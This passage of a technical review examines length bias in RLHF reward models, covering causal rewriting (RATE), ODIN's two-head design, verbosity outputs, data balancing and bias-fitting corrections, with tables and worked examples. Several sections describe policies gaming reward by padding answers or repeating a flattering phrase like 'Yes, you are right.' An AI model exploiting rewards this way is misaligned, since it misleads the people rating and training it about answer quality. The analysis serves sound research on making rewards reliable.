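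An analyst who could measure detail exactly would include it in the regression and get the correct effect of length in every row. But if half the variance of the detail score is noise, the estimated effect of length for the raters who ignore length falls only from 0.2 to 0.17, when it should fall to 0. Length still predicts how much detail an answer has better than the noisy score does, so the regression attributes most of the effect of detail to length. Statistical control therefore removes little of the error when the quality that matters is hard to measure, as usefulness is. Experiments that change the answers can do better.

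### Longer answers with and without more information

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that length matters to judges mainly because longer answers contain more information. They assume that the quality a judge sees has two parts:

$$\text{quality} \propto \text{desirability} + \text{information mass}$$

Desirability covers correctness, consistency, freedom from toxicity and similar qualities that don't depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, measured by a form of entropy. It normally grows with length.

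In a test of this, GPT-4 answered the 805 AlpacaEval instructions in several styles and then judged each version against its own ordinary answers, so a win rate of 50% means no preference. Copying the ordinary answer three times made it much longer without adding information, and its win rate fell below 50%. Answers filled with broad, unrelated details also lost to the ordinary ones. Answers written to be detailed won 66% of the time, and concise ones won 16%.

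People mostly agreed with GPT-4. In a study with 25 participants who worked with language models, detailed answers won 62% of comparisons with ordinary ones, and concise answers won 11%. The participants chose detailed answers slightly less often than GPT-4 did, and they also chose concise answers less often. Ten reward models ranked the three styles in the same order, averaging 4.1 for detailed, 3.2 for ordinary and 1.2 for concise answers. Hu and colleagues present these scores as evidence of length bias in the reward models. Since people ranked the styles in the same order, the scores could equally be evidence that the reward models had learned what people want.

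The preference also has a limit. When GPT-4 wrote answers to a word limit, longer ones did better up to about 700 words:

| Average length (words) | Win rate against ordinary answers (364 words on average) |
|---|---|
| 146 | 20.7% |
| 355 | 47.3% |
| 541 | 62.6% |
| 708 | 71.2% |
| 913 | 67.0% |

The entropy measure kept rising in the last row even as the win rate fell. Hu and colleagues attribute the fall to lower desirability, for instance because very long answers become less consistent. This may be right, but they didn't measure desirability separately, so the theory could explain almost any fall this way. The rising entropy also suggests the measure counts some words that readers don't find informative.

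GPT-4 sometimes preferred padded answers too. When a prompt asked whether a tweet was offensive, GPT-4 preferred a redundant answer of more than 500 words, while the human participants preferred a much shorter one.

Some judges seem to distinguish padding from completeness better than others. In *Judging the Judges*, three judges favoured the expanded answers, but GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 showed no clear preference, with bias scores of −0.04 and −0.12. Yet these two nearly always preferred a complete answer to a truncated one. A simple preference for longer or shorter answers couldn't explain both results. Forcing these two judges' scores to have no correlation with length would mostly remove their preference for complete answers.

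### Rewriting an answer to change one attribute

The experiments above compare styles of answer, which differ in many ways at once. A causal estimate needs two versions of the same answer that differ in a single attribute. The average treatment effect is the mean difference in reward between them:

$$\text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}\big[R(x, y(1)) - R(x, y(0))\big]$$

For length, y(1) is the long version of an answer and y(0) is the short version. A dataset contains only one of the two, so someone has to write the other. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) consider this very hard in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, and give the example of turning an answer of length 100 into its counterpart of length 50.

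In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o to make short answers longer and long answers shorter, and to change nothing else. But GPT-4o also nearly always corrects typos and tends to tidy up the formatting. If people wrote the originals carelessly, a comparison of original and rewrite includes the effect of these corrections as well as the effect of length.

Reber and colleagues solve this by rewriting the answer a second time, to restore the attribute that the first rewrite changed, and comparing the two rewrites. They tested the method by estimating how starting with a vowel affects a film review's score. The effect should be about zero, but they added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel. One of these reviews scored −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, it also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. From those two scores, starting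 with a vowel seems to lower the score by 2 points. GPT-4o then rewrote the new version to start with a vowel again, and the score stayed at −5.6. Because neither rewrite has typos, comparing them gives the correct effect of zero.

For an answer y that starts out short, with Re(y, long) for the lengthened version, the double-rewrite estimate is

$$R\big(\text{Re}(y, \text{long})\big) - R\big(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y, \text{long}), \text{short})\big)$$

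and for an answer that starts out long, the same steps run in the opposite order. Reber and colleagues prove that the average is unbiased under two assumptions. The side changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, so GPT-4o must be as likely to fix a typo when lengthening as when shortening. The effects of the side changes must also simply add to the effect of the attribute, without interacting with it.

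The paper prints some rewritten answers from ELI5, a dataset of simple explanations, with their rewards. Here are three, with the effect of being longer calculated both ways.

| Answer about | Original | Rewrite | Second rewrite | Effect from one rewrite | Effect from two rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solid-state drives (short, long, short) | 0.134 | 0.174 | 0.163 | +0.040 | +0.010 |
| Shaking limbs after a stretch (short, long, short) | 0.113 | 0.127 | 0.138 | +0.013 | −0.011 |
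| Fielding in baseball and cricket (long, short, long) | 0.140 | 0.133 | 0.125 | +0.008 | −0.007 |

In the stretching example, the original has about 70 words, the long version about 120 and the second rewrite about 55. The shortest version gets the highest reward, probably because GPT-4o also made the prose cleaner. Across eight randomly chosen ELI5 examples in the paper, the average effect of being longer is 0.019 with one rewrite and 0.002 with two. Eight examples are too few for a firm estimate, but they show that the second rewrite can matter a lot.

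Reber and colleagues compared the double-rewrite estimate on the full data with a naive one, which subtracts the average reward of answers without an attribute from that of answers with it. For several leading reward models, the naive method gave much larger effects for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. They conclude that length bias in rewards "may actually be mainly an artifact" of naive evaluation. They also examined a reward model designed to reduce several biases of an earlier one, including length bias. It had improved less on length than it first appeared, according to the double-rewrite estimate, and may have started to penalise complexity.

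An experiment with HelpSteer data shows why the naive method fails for named attributes. Reber and colleagues selected answers so that helpfulness and complexity occurred together increasingly often. The naive estimate of helpfulness's effect grew even though the reward model hadn't changed, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed nearly constant.

Rewriting an answer to change one named attribute can also change its length. One answer in HelpSteer is the single word "Drama". Asked to make it more complex, GPT-4o produced an elaborate passage on drama's "myriad forms and multifaceted expressions". Asked to simplify that passage, it used plainer words but kept the answer long. The double-rewrite method compares these two long answers, so most of the effect of length cancels, as intended.

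The method works less well when the first rewrite destroys information. In another HelpSteer example, GPT-4o had to turn a helpful summary of a conversation about anxiety treatment into an unhelpful one, and reduced it to "There are pills and talking." Asked to make that helpful again, it could only request more details. The reward was 0.164 for the original, 0.047 for the first rewrite and 0.040 for the second. The double-rewrite estimate for this answer is therefore slightly negative, as if helpfulness lowered the reward, because the second rewrite could not restore the lost content.

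Length has the same problem. Shortening a long answer can remove facts, and lengthening the short version may bring back the word count without the facts. The fielding answer may be an example, since its second rewrite scored lower than the original even though both were long. Such a loss violates the assumption that side changes don't depend on direction. When the rewriter adds or removes words but few facts, the length estimate mostly measures the effect of wordiness. A small effect is then good evidence that padding does little to raise the reward model's scores, but weaker evidence about how much detail raises them. Lost information may also partly explain the small effects for helpfulness.

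Lengthening short answers can have a different effect from shortening long ones, and RATE estimates both effects. A developer worried that a policy will learn to pad its answers should look at the effect of lengthening short answers.

### Is zero correlation the right target?

Shen and colleagues treat length as a shortcut, a confounding factor in their causal diagram that keeps the reward model from learning what people really want. They argue that longer output need not contain more helpful information, and that annotators may simply favour it. In one of their examples, a user asks for a sentence that uses the saying "a stitch in time saves nine". A policy trained on an ordinary reward model writes two sentences about car repairs. The policy trained with their correction writes one shorter sentence, which says that fixing a leak "right away is a stitch in time saves nine". This answer is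 more concise but ungrammatical, so it is a weak example of a shorter answer being better.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues go further and require the reward to be statistically independent of length. They start from counterfactual invariance, the reasonable principle that the reward should stay the same if only the length of an answer changes. They then argue that such a reward must be independent of length. That step relies on their causal diagram, in which the part of an answer that length doesn't affect is itself independent of length.

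The worked example violates this assumption. The true rating, 0.5 × detail, is invariant in the sense that matters, because it stays the same when only padding changes the length. But it has a correlation of 0.89 with length because detail makes answers longer. A developer who required ratings to be independent of length would have to reject the true rating. Whether invariance implies zero correlation therefore depends on whether the things raters rightly value also make answers longer.

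Wang, Zhao and colleagues also test a milder version, which requires independence from length separately among the chosen answers and among the rejected ones. If chosen answers are longer on average, the overall reward can still rise somewhat with length. In a footnote, they say that by "true" causality they mean what the user believes to be true, which implies that someone has to decide what counts as spurious.

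Even a developer who accepts that length is a sign of detail has a good reason to remove its effect from the reward before training a policy. In the worked example, suppose a reward model's only input is the length of an answer. Its best estimate of the rating is 0.2 × length, which is quite good on existing answers. But a policy trained on that estimate gets a reward of 0.2 for each unit of padding, without adding any detail. The risk is smaller if the developer only uses the reward model to choose among answers from a policy that never trained on it, because length still reflects detail in those answers about as well as it did in the original ones.

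Some of the doubts about a target of zero come from people who build corrections. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) train a reward model so that its rewards correlate as little as possible with a fitted curve of reward against length, but they write in their discussion of limitations that further study is needed on whether the right correlation is zero. People often prefer thorough explanations with supporting evidence, which tend to be longer, and users sometimes explicitly ask for long answers.

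The chosen answer was the longer one in 58% of their test pairs, so a reward model that agreed with every label would also favour the longer answer 58% of the time. Some of those labels are surely biased, but nobody knows how many. Zhao and colleagues also found that reward rose steeply with length up to about 100 tokens, then levelled off or in some cases fell slightly. This could be a bias that fades in longer answers, or it could be that very short answers often leave out something the user needs. Removing the whole effect of length on reward might therefore remove a reasonable penalty on incomplete answers.

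For mathematics problems, Fein and colleagues aim for rewards that don't vary with length when correctness is the same, "not global length neutrality". This seems the better target where someone can check correctness, because the reward can still rise with length if longer solutions are more often right. It is harder to apply to advice or essays, where it is less clear what to hold constant. Lamparth and colleagues warn that suppressing length uniformly can remove informative content, and the worked example shows this with numbers.

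People on both sides would remove the reward for padding, and they disagree mostly about whether a developer can do that without also penalising detail. Removing some legitimate reward for length may be acceptable when detail is hard to measure and the policy will train for a long time. If the reward model barely responds to padding, it would do more harm than good.

### Questions to answer before choosing a correction

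1. Does the correlation remain among answers to the same prompt? If not, the prompts probably explain it, and a length penalty could teach the policy to write too little.

2. What do the extra words contain? A developer can read fifty or so pairs with a large difference in length and note whether the longer answer adds facts, follows a request for length or repeats itself. If most of the extra words are useful, subtracting length will remove a lot of the reward for detail.

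3. Does the reward rise when someone adds padding? Expanding answers without adding facts tests this directly. Rewriting twice helps to cancel other changes, but someone should read a sample to check that the facts survived.

4. Does the reward fall when someone removes useful information? It should, and it should still do so after the correction.

5. Is the relation the same at all lengths? If reward rises only up to 100 tokens, a constant penalty per token will punish long answers for a bias they don't benefit from.

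6. Will a policy train on the reward? If so, even a small reward for padding matters, because the policy can collect it again and again. A developer who only ranks existing answers can tolerate more.

7. How long should answers be for the people who will read them? A doctor checking a dose and a student learning a topic may want different lengths even when every extra sentence is accurate. No analysis of old ratings can answer this, unless the raters had the same needs as the readers.

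## Training a reward model with a separate length head

A developer who decides that length should not earn reward can build the correction into the reward model. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, gave a reward model two outputs, or heads. The length head learns to follow length, and the quality head learns to predict raters' choices without following it. The developer then discards the length head and trains the policy on the quality head alone. (In this section, "Chen and colleagues" means this group, not the one that analysed PRISM.)

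### The two heads and their losses

An ordinary reward model ends in a linear layer, a list of weights that turns the network's internal features of an answer into one number. ODIN has two such lists, W_Q and W_L, on the same features f:

$$r^Q(x,y) = W_Q \cdot f(x,y) \qquad\qquad r^L(x,y) = W_L \cdot f(x,y)$$

The ranking loss is the Bradley–Terry loss applied to the sum of the two outputs:

$$L_R = -\log \sigma\Big(\big[r^Q(x,y_c) + r^L(x,y_c)\big] - \big[r^Q(x,y_r) + r^L(x,y_r)\big]\Big)$$

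This trains the heads to predict preferences together but does not push them to differ. If the chosen answer's total is 2 higher, the loss is the same whether the quality head contributes all of the difference or none of it.

The length loss determines the split:

$$L_L = \big|\rho(r^Q, \text{length})\big| - \rho(r^L, \text{length})$$

Here ρ is the ordinary correlation over a batch, the examples that the model processes together before each update. The loss reaches its minimum of −1 when the quality head has no correlation with length and the length head correlates perfectly with it. The absolute value prevents the quality head from lowering the loss by penalising long answers.

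The second part of the length loss keeps the length head from learning quality, because a head whose output correlates perfectly with length is a straight-line function of length alone. Without this part, the length head could learn much of what makes an answer good, and the developer would lose that information when discarding the head.

The orthogonality loss is the size of the product of the two weight vectors:

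$$L_O = |W_Q \cdot W_L|$$

The penalty is zero when the two heads' weight vectors are perpendicular, and it discourages the heads from relying on the same features. Perpendicular weights can still produce correlated outputs. If two features correlate at 0.8 and each head uses a different one, the outputs also correlate at 0.8. Chen and colleagues expect the combined losses to push the network to represent length and quality along separate directions.

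If W_Q were zero, the quality head would give every answer the same score. This would satisfy the orthogonality loss and the quality head's part of the length loss, but only the length head would contribute to the predictions, and a policy trained on the quality head would learn nothing. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues use weight normalisation, which divides a weight vector by its own size so that training can't shrink it to zero.

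The full objective is

$$L = L_R + \lambda_L\big[L_L(y_c) + L_L(y_r)\big] + \lambda_O L_O$$

and they set both λ_L and λ_O to 1 without much tuning. The length loss appears twice, once for the chosen answers in the batch and once for the rejected ones.

### Accuracy and correlation with length

Chen and colleagues started from Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, and used the human-written conversations in OpenAssistant. They made a training example from every possible pair of answers that people had ranked for the same prompt, which gave 22,065 pairs according to *ODIN*. The chosen answer was longer in 66% of the test pairs.

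| Reward model | Correlation with length | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.451 | 70.1% |
| Two heads, no orthogonality loss | −0.05 | 70.1% |
| Two heads, all losses | −0.03 | 69.2% |

The length loss accounts for nearly all of the drop in correlation between the quality head's score and length. Adding the orthogonality loss brings the correlation slightly closer to zero and lowers accuracy by 0.9 points, although Chen and colleagues report that it led to better policies. With all the losses, two measures of rank correlation also fell below 0.01, so the quality head's score doesn't simply rise with length, even nonlinearly.

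The small loss of accuracy is encouraging, because always picking the longer answer would match 66% of the labels. Chen and colleagues conclude that the quality head makes better use of the content.

### Policies trained on the quality head

To see whether policies improved, Chen and colleagues trained Vicuna with two reinforcement learning algorithms, the widely used PPO and the simpler ReMax, under many settings. GPT-4 then compared each policy's answers with the original Vicuna's on 300 open-ended prompts, seeing every pair in both orders. They summarised the verdicts as

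$$\text{win score} = 50 + 100 \times \frac{\text{wins} - \text{losses}}{n}$$

A policy that wins 60% of comparisons and loses 20% scores 90. Because GPT-4 favours long answers, the paper compares each method's best score at each average length.

With both algorithms, ODIN's best scores were higher than the ordinary reward model's at every average length from 210 tokens up. (Vicuna's own answers averaged 220.) ODIN led even though some of the ordinary model's runs used a length penalty or a cap on extreme rewards. The ordinary model also had more runs, and picking the best of many runs on the same 300 prompts tends to inflate the result, so this selection is unlikely to explain ODIN's lead.

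Chen and colleagues compared ODIN policies with length-penalty policies of similar average length, at 230, 245 and 260 tokens for ReMax and at 230 and 240 for PPO. GPT-4 and eight college students judged the answers. They report that the judges preferred ODIN's policies, most clearly at 260 tokens, but they show the results in a bar chart without printed percentages.

The human study used 60 prompts per comparison, so a win rate near 50% would have a standard error of about 6 points. The reported counts also don't quite match, since eight students rating 90 samples each produce 720 ratings, but five comparisons with 60 prompts and three ratings per prompt would need 900. The guidelines told the students to value directness and brevity, so the study measures a preference for good concise answers more than what uninstructed users would prefer.

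One of the paper's examples shows the kind of improvement Chen and colleagues wanted. When asked to prove that 3 + 5 = 9, the ODIN policy generates an 18-token response stating that this is incorrect and that the sum is 8. The length-penalty policy uses 69 tokens to make the same correction, repeat it, and add that it is glad it could help.

On standard benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, the policies scored almost the same whichever reward model trained them. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, ODIN scored 34.6% against 33.9% at 230 tokens, a difference of about six questions out of 817.

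### Has the quality head stopped favouring length?

A correlation near zero suggests that it has. The accuracy on two kinds of test pair suggests otherwise:

| Reward model | Accuracy when the chosen answer is longer | Accuracy when it is shorter | Picks the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.8% | 39.3% | 78% |
| Two heads, no orthogonality loss | 83.3% | 44.8% | 74% |
| Two heads, all losses | 82.4% | 45.4% | 73% |

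Raters picked the longer answer in 66% of pairs, and the last column follows from that share and the other columns. The quality head still picks the longer answer in 73% of pairs, and when raters preferred the shorter answer, it picks that answer less than half the time. A reward model that was right 69% of the time, whether raters preferred the longer or the shorter answer, would pick the longer one in only 56% of pairs.

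The correlation with length almost disappeared, but the gap between the two accuracies shrank by only about a fifth, from 47.5 to 37 points. This may be partly because accuracy depends on two answers to the same prompt, while the length loss mostly compares answers to different prompts. It compares the chosen answers in a batch with one another, and the rejected answers with one another.

The following invented batch shows what can go wrong:

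| Prompt | Rejected answer: length, reward | Chosen answer: length, reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 200, 2 | 220, 3 |
| B | 400, 3 | 420, 4 |
| C | 600, 2 | 620, 3 |

The correlation between reward and length is exactly zero among the three chosen answers and among the three rejected ones, and 0.04 across all six. Yet for every prompt, the longer answer's reward is one point higher, so a policy trained on these rewards would learn to write longer answers.

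A reward model can easily reach such a state because adding the same amount to the scores of all answers to a prompt doesn't affect the ranking loss. If the quality head's scores rise with length, it can cancel the overall correlation by scoring all answers lower on prompts that usually get long ones, without changing how it ranks answers to the same prompt. Chen and colleagues don't report a within-prompt correlation, so it is unknown whether their quality head did this.

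The lopsided accuracy could also arise if the quality head rewards useful detail but often fails to penalise factual errors. It would then make most of its mistakes in favour of longer answers, even if it did not reward length itself. Padding answers without adding facts would help distinguish the two explanations.

Developers could close the loophole by subtracting each prompt's average reward and average length before computing the correlation. In the invented batch, the correlation would then be 1, and the length loss would penalize it. But the loss would also remove more of any reward for detail that makes one answer longer than another.

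### What happens to detail

In the worked example from the previous section, the true rating is 0.5 × detail and length is 2 × detail + padding. Raters don't care about length itself. Suppose that the two heads learn from these ratings, and for simplicity that the length loss uses one correlation over all answers. Writing d for detail and p for padding, they can divide the rating like this:

$$0.5\,d = \underbrace{(0.1\,d - 0.2\,p)}_{\text{quality head}} + \underbrace{0.2\,(2d + p)}_{\text{length head}}$$

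The sum of the two heads matches the true rating, so the ranking loss is at its minimum. The length head correlates perfectly with length and the quality head doesn't correlate with it at all, so the length loss is −1. The weights on detail and padding are (0.1, −0.2) for the quality head and (0.4, 0.2) for the length head. Their dot product is 0.04 − 0.04 = 0, so the orthogonality loss is also at its minimum.

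This split is a perfect separation by all three losses, but its quality head gives the same reward as subtracting 0.2 × length, with the same lost credit for detail and the same penalty on padding. If the quality head kept the full 0.5 × detail, its output would have a correlation of 0.89 with length and the length loss could be no lower than −0.11, so training would favor the distorted split.

Real features are less tidy than this, and the network can learn many other arrangements. But the losses don't depend on why longer answers won, so a useful example and a repeated paragraph affect them in the same way to the extent that both add length.

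An offset for each prompt leaves the reward for length in place, while a strict separation removes part of the reward for detail. A reported correlation of −0.03 could occur with either problem or both.

### ODIN on other data

Zhao and colleagues retrained ODIN as a baseline for their fitted-curve method, using Anthropic's human-labelled conversations and two newer base models. The table gives accuracy separately for pairs where the chosen answer was longer and pairs where it was shorter.

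| Reward model | Qwen2.5-7B, longer | Qwen2.5-7B, shorter | Gemma2-9B, longer | Gemma2-9B, shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.7% | 56.9% | 80.9% | 47.6% |
| Length penalty | 79.8% | 59.0% | 79.4% | 51.8% |
| ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 76.8% | 56.7% |
| Fitted curve | 73.6% | 65.7% | 69.1% | 66.4% |

The pattern from the original experiment holds up. ODIN narrows the gap between the columns but leaves much of it, while overall accuracy stays almost the same with Qwen and rises from 66.4% to 67.8% with Gemma. With Qwen, ODIN does only slightly better than a simple length penalty. The fitted curve narrows the gap much more, so at least some of the gap ODIN leaves is avoidable with this data. However, Zhao and colleagues had more reason to tune their own method than a competitor's.

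Their main objection is that ODIN's correlation measures only a linear relation, so a score that rises up to a medium length and then falls can have a correlation of zero. They found something like this with best-of-eight selection, where ODIN mostly shifted the choices from long answers to medium-length ones, without choosing many more short ones. Rank correlations can miss such a pattern too, because the rise and the fall can still cancel.

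With best-of-eight selection, ODIN cut the average answer from 148 to 115 tokens for Qwen and from 179 to 168 for Gemma. The length-controlled win rate, an estimate of how often the answers would win if both answers were the same length, rose by 3.1 points for Qwen and 0.6 for Gemma. Zhao and colleagues also used each reward model to relabel preference pairs for direct preference optimisation. ODIN's labels raised the length-controlled win rate by 0.4 and 0.6 points. A win rate on this benchmark's 805 prompts has a standard error of nearly 2 points, so only the 3.1-point gain is large enough to suggest a real improvement.

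### Rated verbosity as a separate output

The HelpSteer2 reward models also have a separate output for verbosity, which Wang and colleagues expect to help separate wordiness from quality. Like ODIN, they have several linear outputs on shared features, but they are trained differently.

| | ODIN | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| The separate output predicts | Number of tokens | Raters' verbosity score |
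| The quality output learns from | Choices between answers | Helpfulness scores |
| Penalty if the quality output follows length | Yes | No |
| When training a policy | Discard the length head | Choose a weight for each output |

HelpSteer2's loss has no term connecting the helpfulness and verbosity outputs, so any extra credit that raters gave wordy answers stays in the helpfulness output. Learning to predict verbosity might even make that credit easier to learn, because the shared features would then represent wordiness more clearly.

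The developer can separate length from helpfulness only when combining the model's outputs. Wang and colleagues gave verbosity a weight of −0.4 on RewardBench, which could in principle cancel the credit for wordiness in the helpfulness score. In HelpSteer2, however, answers rated one point higher on verbosity are rated only about 0.1 points higher on helpfulness on average. At the helpfulness weight of 0.65, that difference adds less than 0.07 to the reward, while the verbosity weight subtracts 0.4, about six times as much. Some of the penalty probably offsets the bonus for complexity, and the relation between verbosity and helpfulness could be stronger among answers to the same prompt, but the weight doesn't look like a correction based on measurements of raters' bias.

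Rated verbosity has an advantage over a token count because raters judge it relative to the prompt. Someone could combine the two designs by training the helpfulness output to be uncorrelated with rated verbosity. The result would depend less on which prompts need long answers, but it could also remove credit for detail, since a high verbosity score can mean rich detail.

### Later designs and other attributes

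A quality head that ignores length is a poor fit for prompts that ask for a long answer. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, therefore adapt the correction to the prompt. Zhao and colleagues describe it as adding a component that analyses the prompt and reweights the reward accordingly. A simple way to write a reward of this kind is

$$R(x,y) = r^Q(x,y) + w(x)\,r^L(x,y)$$

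where w(x) is close to 0 when length shouldn't count and larger when the prompt calls for a fuller answer. In the worked example, a weight of 1 would restore the whole reward for detail. If the raters also liked length itself, the same weight would bring back the reward for padding. Bu and colleagues report less unnecessary verbosity and better answers overall. The prompt can indicate how long an answer should be, but it can't show whether the extra words in a particular answer are useful.

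ODIN is also limited to length. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) points out that such methods generally handle one bias, which researchers have to identify in advance. Adding heads for other attributes is easy when a program can count the attribute, as with bullet points. It is harder for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user, because someone has to label the examples.

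Several newer methods address both length and sycophancy. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) divides the reward model's internal representation into a part that should determine the reward and a part that shouldn't, and reports much less sensitivity to both. For length, it plots the average reward of chosen solutions to mathematics problems against their length. The solutions again answer different prompts, so even if the line is flat, the model could still prefer the longer of two solutions to the same problem.

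*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) tests sycophancy more directly, using answers that flatter the user but are wrong. It reports that its correction helps the reward model focus on quality rather than flattery. This kind of test gives stronger evidence than a correlation because the flattering answer is known to be worse.

*BiasReducer* (2026) comes closest to extending ODIN's idea of a dedicated length output. It assigns separate internal dimensions to length, confidence and sycophancy. It learns the length dimension from differences in word count, and uses controlled rewrites that lengthen or shorten an answer to show how that dimension changes. The method then edits the final layer of an existing reward model to make it less dependent on the attribute, without retraining the whole model. It also selects which attributes most need the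 edit for each new dataset.

The rewrites address the weakness in ODIN's batch correlation, because both versions answer the same prompt and any offset for that prompt cancels out. They don't fully separate length from detail. If the rewriter adds facts when it lengthens an answer, the length dimension may also represent those facts, and the edit would then reduce the reward for them.

Covering more attributes also doesn't guarantee a better policy. Lamparth and colleagues argue that taking one attribute out of the reward can lead a policy to exploit another attribute correlated with the first. They show mathematically that even when several attributes are corrected at once, developers can't detect this by testing the reward model only on existing answers, because the policy may write answers unlike any of them.

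## Other corrections in the data, the training and the scores

ODIN requires training a new reward model with an extra head. A developer can also change the preference pairs before training, change what the reward model or the policy optimises, or adjust the scores after training. Adjusting the scores usually takes the least work, because it can be applied to a reward model that somebody else has already trained.

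### In the preference pairs

In 2023, Singhal and colleagues tried three changes to the training pairs. One of them, length balancing, groups the pairs by how much longer or shorter the preferred answer is, in bins 10 tokens wide. It then discards pairs until each bin has as many as the bin for the opposite length difference. If the preferred answer is about 20 tokens longer in 300 pairs and about 20 tokens shorter in 200, length balancing discards 100 of the 300. After that, knowing which answer is longer doesn't help predict which one is preferred.

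Random pairing adds pairs in which the rejected answer to a prompt is labelled as better for that prompt than the preferred answer to some other prompt. The off-topic answer may be long and well written, so the reward model has to compare answers with the prompt. Singhal and colleagues didn't design this with length in mind, but it may help partly because preferred answers tend to be longer, so the added pairs slightly favour shorter answers.

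The third change keeps only the pairs on which an earlier reward model had little confidence, about half of the total. It tests the idea that a small set of easy pairs teaches the model to favour longer responses. Each cell gives the reward model's accuracy, then the within-prompt correlation between reward and length.

| Training pairs | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70%, 0.55 | 80%, 0.67 |
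| Length balancing | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
| Low-confidence pairs only | 58.8%, 0.67 | 59.5%, 0.31 | 77.2%, 0.57 |
| Random pairing | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80%, 0.43 |

On WebGPT, balancing removed the preference for length, but the resulting reward model was barely more accurate than chance. The smaller amount of data may explain some of the drop, but more likely the model had learned little besides length. On RLCD, the correlation between length and reward hardly changed. Balancing evens out length but not the features that come with it, such as lists or extra detail, and the RLCD model may have been rewarding those.

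The policies trained on these reward models gave mixed results. With balanced Stack data, answers averaged 148 tokens, shorter than the starting model's 203, and the simulated judges preferred them to the standard policy's answers 57% of the time. With balanced RLCD data, they did so 44% of the time, and no successful run was reported for WebGPT. With random pairing, the judges preferred the new policy's answers 49% of the time on WebGPT, 58% on Stack and 44% on RLCD. The RLCD answers from random pairing averaged 112 tokens, against 94 for the standard policy, even though the random-pairing reward model had the lower correlation with length.

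Balancing assumes that the surplus of long winners is bias. If long answers win because they are more complete, it discards good evidence.

When developers curate data against length, the typical failure in newer reward models seems to be overcorrection, as in Fein and colleagues' test with verbose solutions. Developers discover the overcorrection only after training the model.

### While the reward model trains

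Shen and colleagues used a technique called a product of experts, in which a second reward model is meant to capture the preference for length. This model had 560 million parameters, compared with 7 billion for the main one. They gave it a higher learning rate and added random noise to its input so that it would learn crude patterns rather than meaning. Both models are trained together on the same labels, and the developer discards the small one before training the policy.

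In simplified form, the method adds the two models' margins on a pair before computing the loss, so the main model learns mostly from pairs that the small model predicts badly. Suppose that the small model scores the longer answer 1.5 higher and the main model still scores both answers equally. The combined margin then gives the longer answer an 82% probability of winning. The training update to the main model is proportional to the probability given to the losing answer, which is 18% if the longer answer won and 82% if the shorter one did. The main model therefore learns about four and a half times as much from the pair if the shorter answer won.

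The correction modestly reduced the correlation between reward and length across three base models, from 0.39 to 0.30, from 0.28 to 0.22 and from 0.18 to 0.15. In one set of runs, policy training made answers 34% longer with an ordinary reward model and 14% longer with the corrected one. Human judges preferred the corrected policy, which had a 57% win rate, counting each tie as half a win. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the method only partly removes the bias.

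The loss doesn't tie the small model to length. The method assumes that length is the easiest thing to learn, so the method is useful when a bias is hard to measure, but it is also hard to check. In one comparison at several model sizes, models with the small model's design came within 1 percentage point of the main model's accuracy at predicting raters' choices. A model that had learned only length would probably have done worse, so the small model may have learned something about real quality too.

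Later methods measure length directly. In the causal regularisation of Wang, Zhao and colleagues, the developer sorts answers into bins by length and penalises any difference between the bins' rewards:

$$L = L_{BT} + \lambda \sum_{m,m'} \text{MMD}(P_m, P_{m'})$$

L_BT is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss and P_m is the distribution of rewards in bin m. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far apart two distributions are by finding the smooth function whose average differs most between them. It is zero when the distributions are the same. Requiring zero MMD is stricter than requiring zero correlation, because the rewards in every bin must have the same spread as well as the same average.

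Wang, Zhao and colleagues report that their method produced better policies than an ordinary reward model with a length penalty, but they show the length results only in plots and give numbers only for sycophancy. They built training pairs in which "Yes, you are right." began the chosen answer 80% of the time and the rejected answer the other 20%. With an ordinary reward model, the policy used the phrase in all 50 sampled answers on 93% of test prompts. Their full penalty lowered this to 63%, and the milder version, which treats chosen and rejected answers separately, lowered it to 20%.

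The milder version may have done better because it doesn't conflict with the labels. A perfect judge of correctness would, on average, give higher rewards to answers with the phrase, since most correct answers have it. Only the full penalty treats that difference as an error. The same reasoning applies to length whenever better answers tend to be longer, so the milder version seems safer. Both versions mix answers to different prompts in each bin, so they share the loophole in ODIN's batch correlation.

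The bias-fitting method of Zhao and colleagues doesn't assume that the relation between length and reward is a straight line. They first train an ordinary reward model, bias included. Then a small network, which sees only an answer's length, learns a curve f that follows the rewards as closely as possible. Finally, the reward model trains on

$$L = L_{BT} + \big|\rho\big(r, f(\text{length})\big)\big|$$

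so it must predict raters' choices while its rewards stop following the curve. The two networks take turns, eight steps each, because a reward model that has escaped one curve may settle into another.

Suppose that answers of 50, 100 and 150 tokens get rewards of 1, 2 and 1. The correlation of reward with length is zero, but the curve can reproduce the rise and fall exactly, and its correlation with the rewards is 1. In general, the highest correlation that any curve can reach is

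$$\rho_{max} = \sqrt{\frac{\text{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[r \mid \text{length}]\big)}{\text{Var}(r)}}$$

which is zero only if the average reward is the same at every length.

Zhao and colleagues used the reward models to pick the best of eight answers and to relabel pairs for direct preference optimisation (DPO). The table gives length-controlled win rates against the starting model. Mean lengths, in tokens, are in brackets.

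| Use and reward model | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Best of eight, ordinary | 68.3% (148) | 62.9% (179) |
| Best of eight, length penalty | 69.2% (144) | 62.7% (158) |
| Best of eight, fitted curve | 72.6% (125) | 66.7% (123) |
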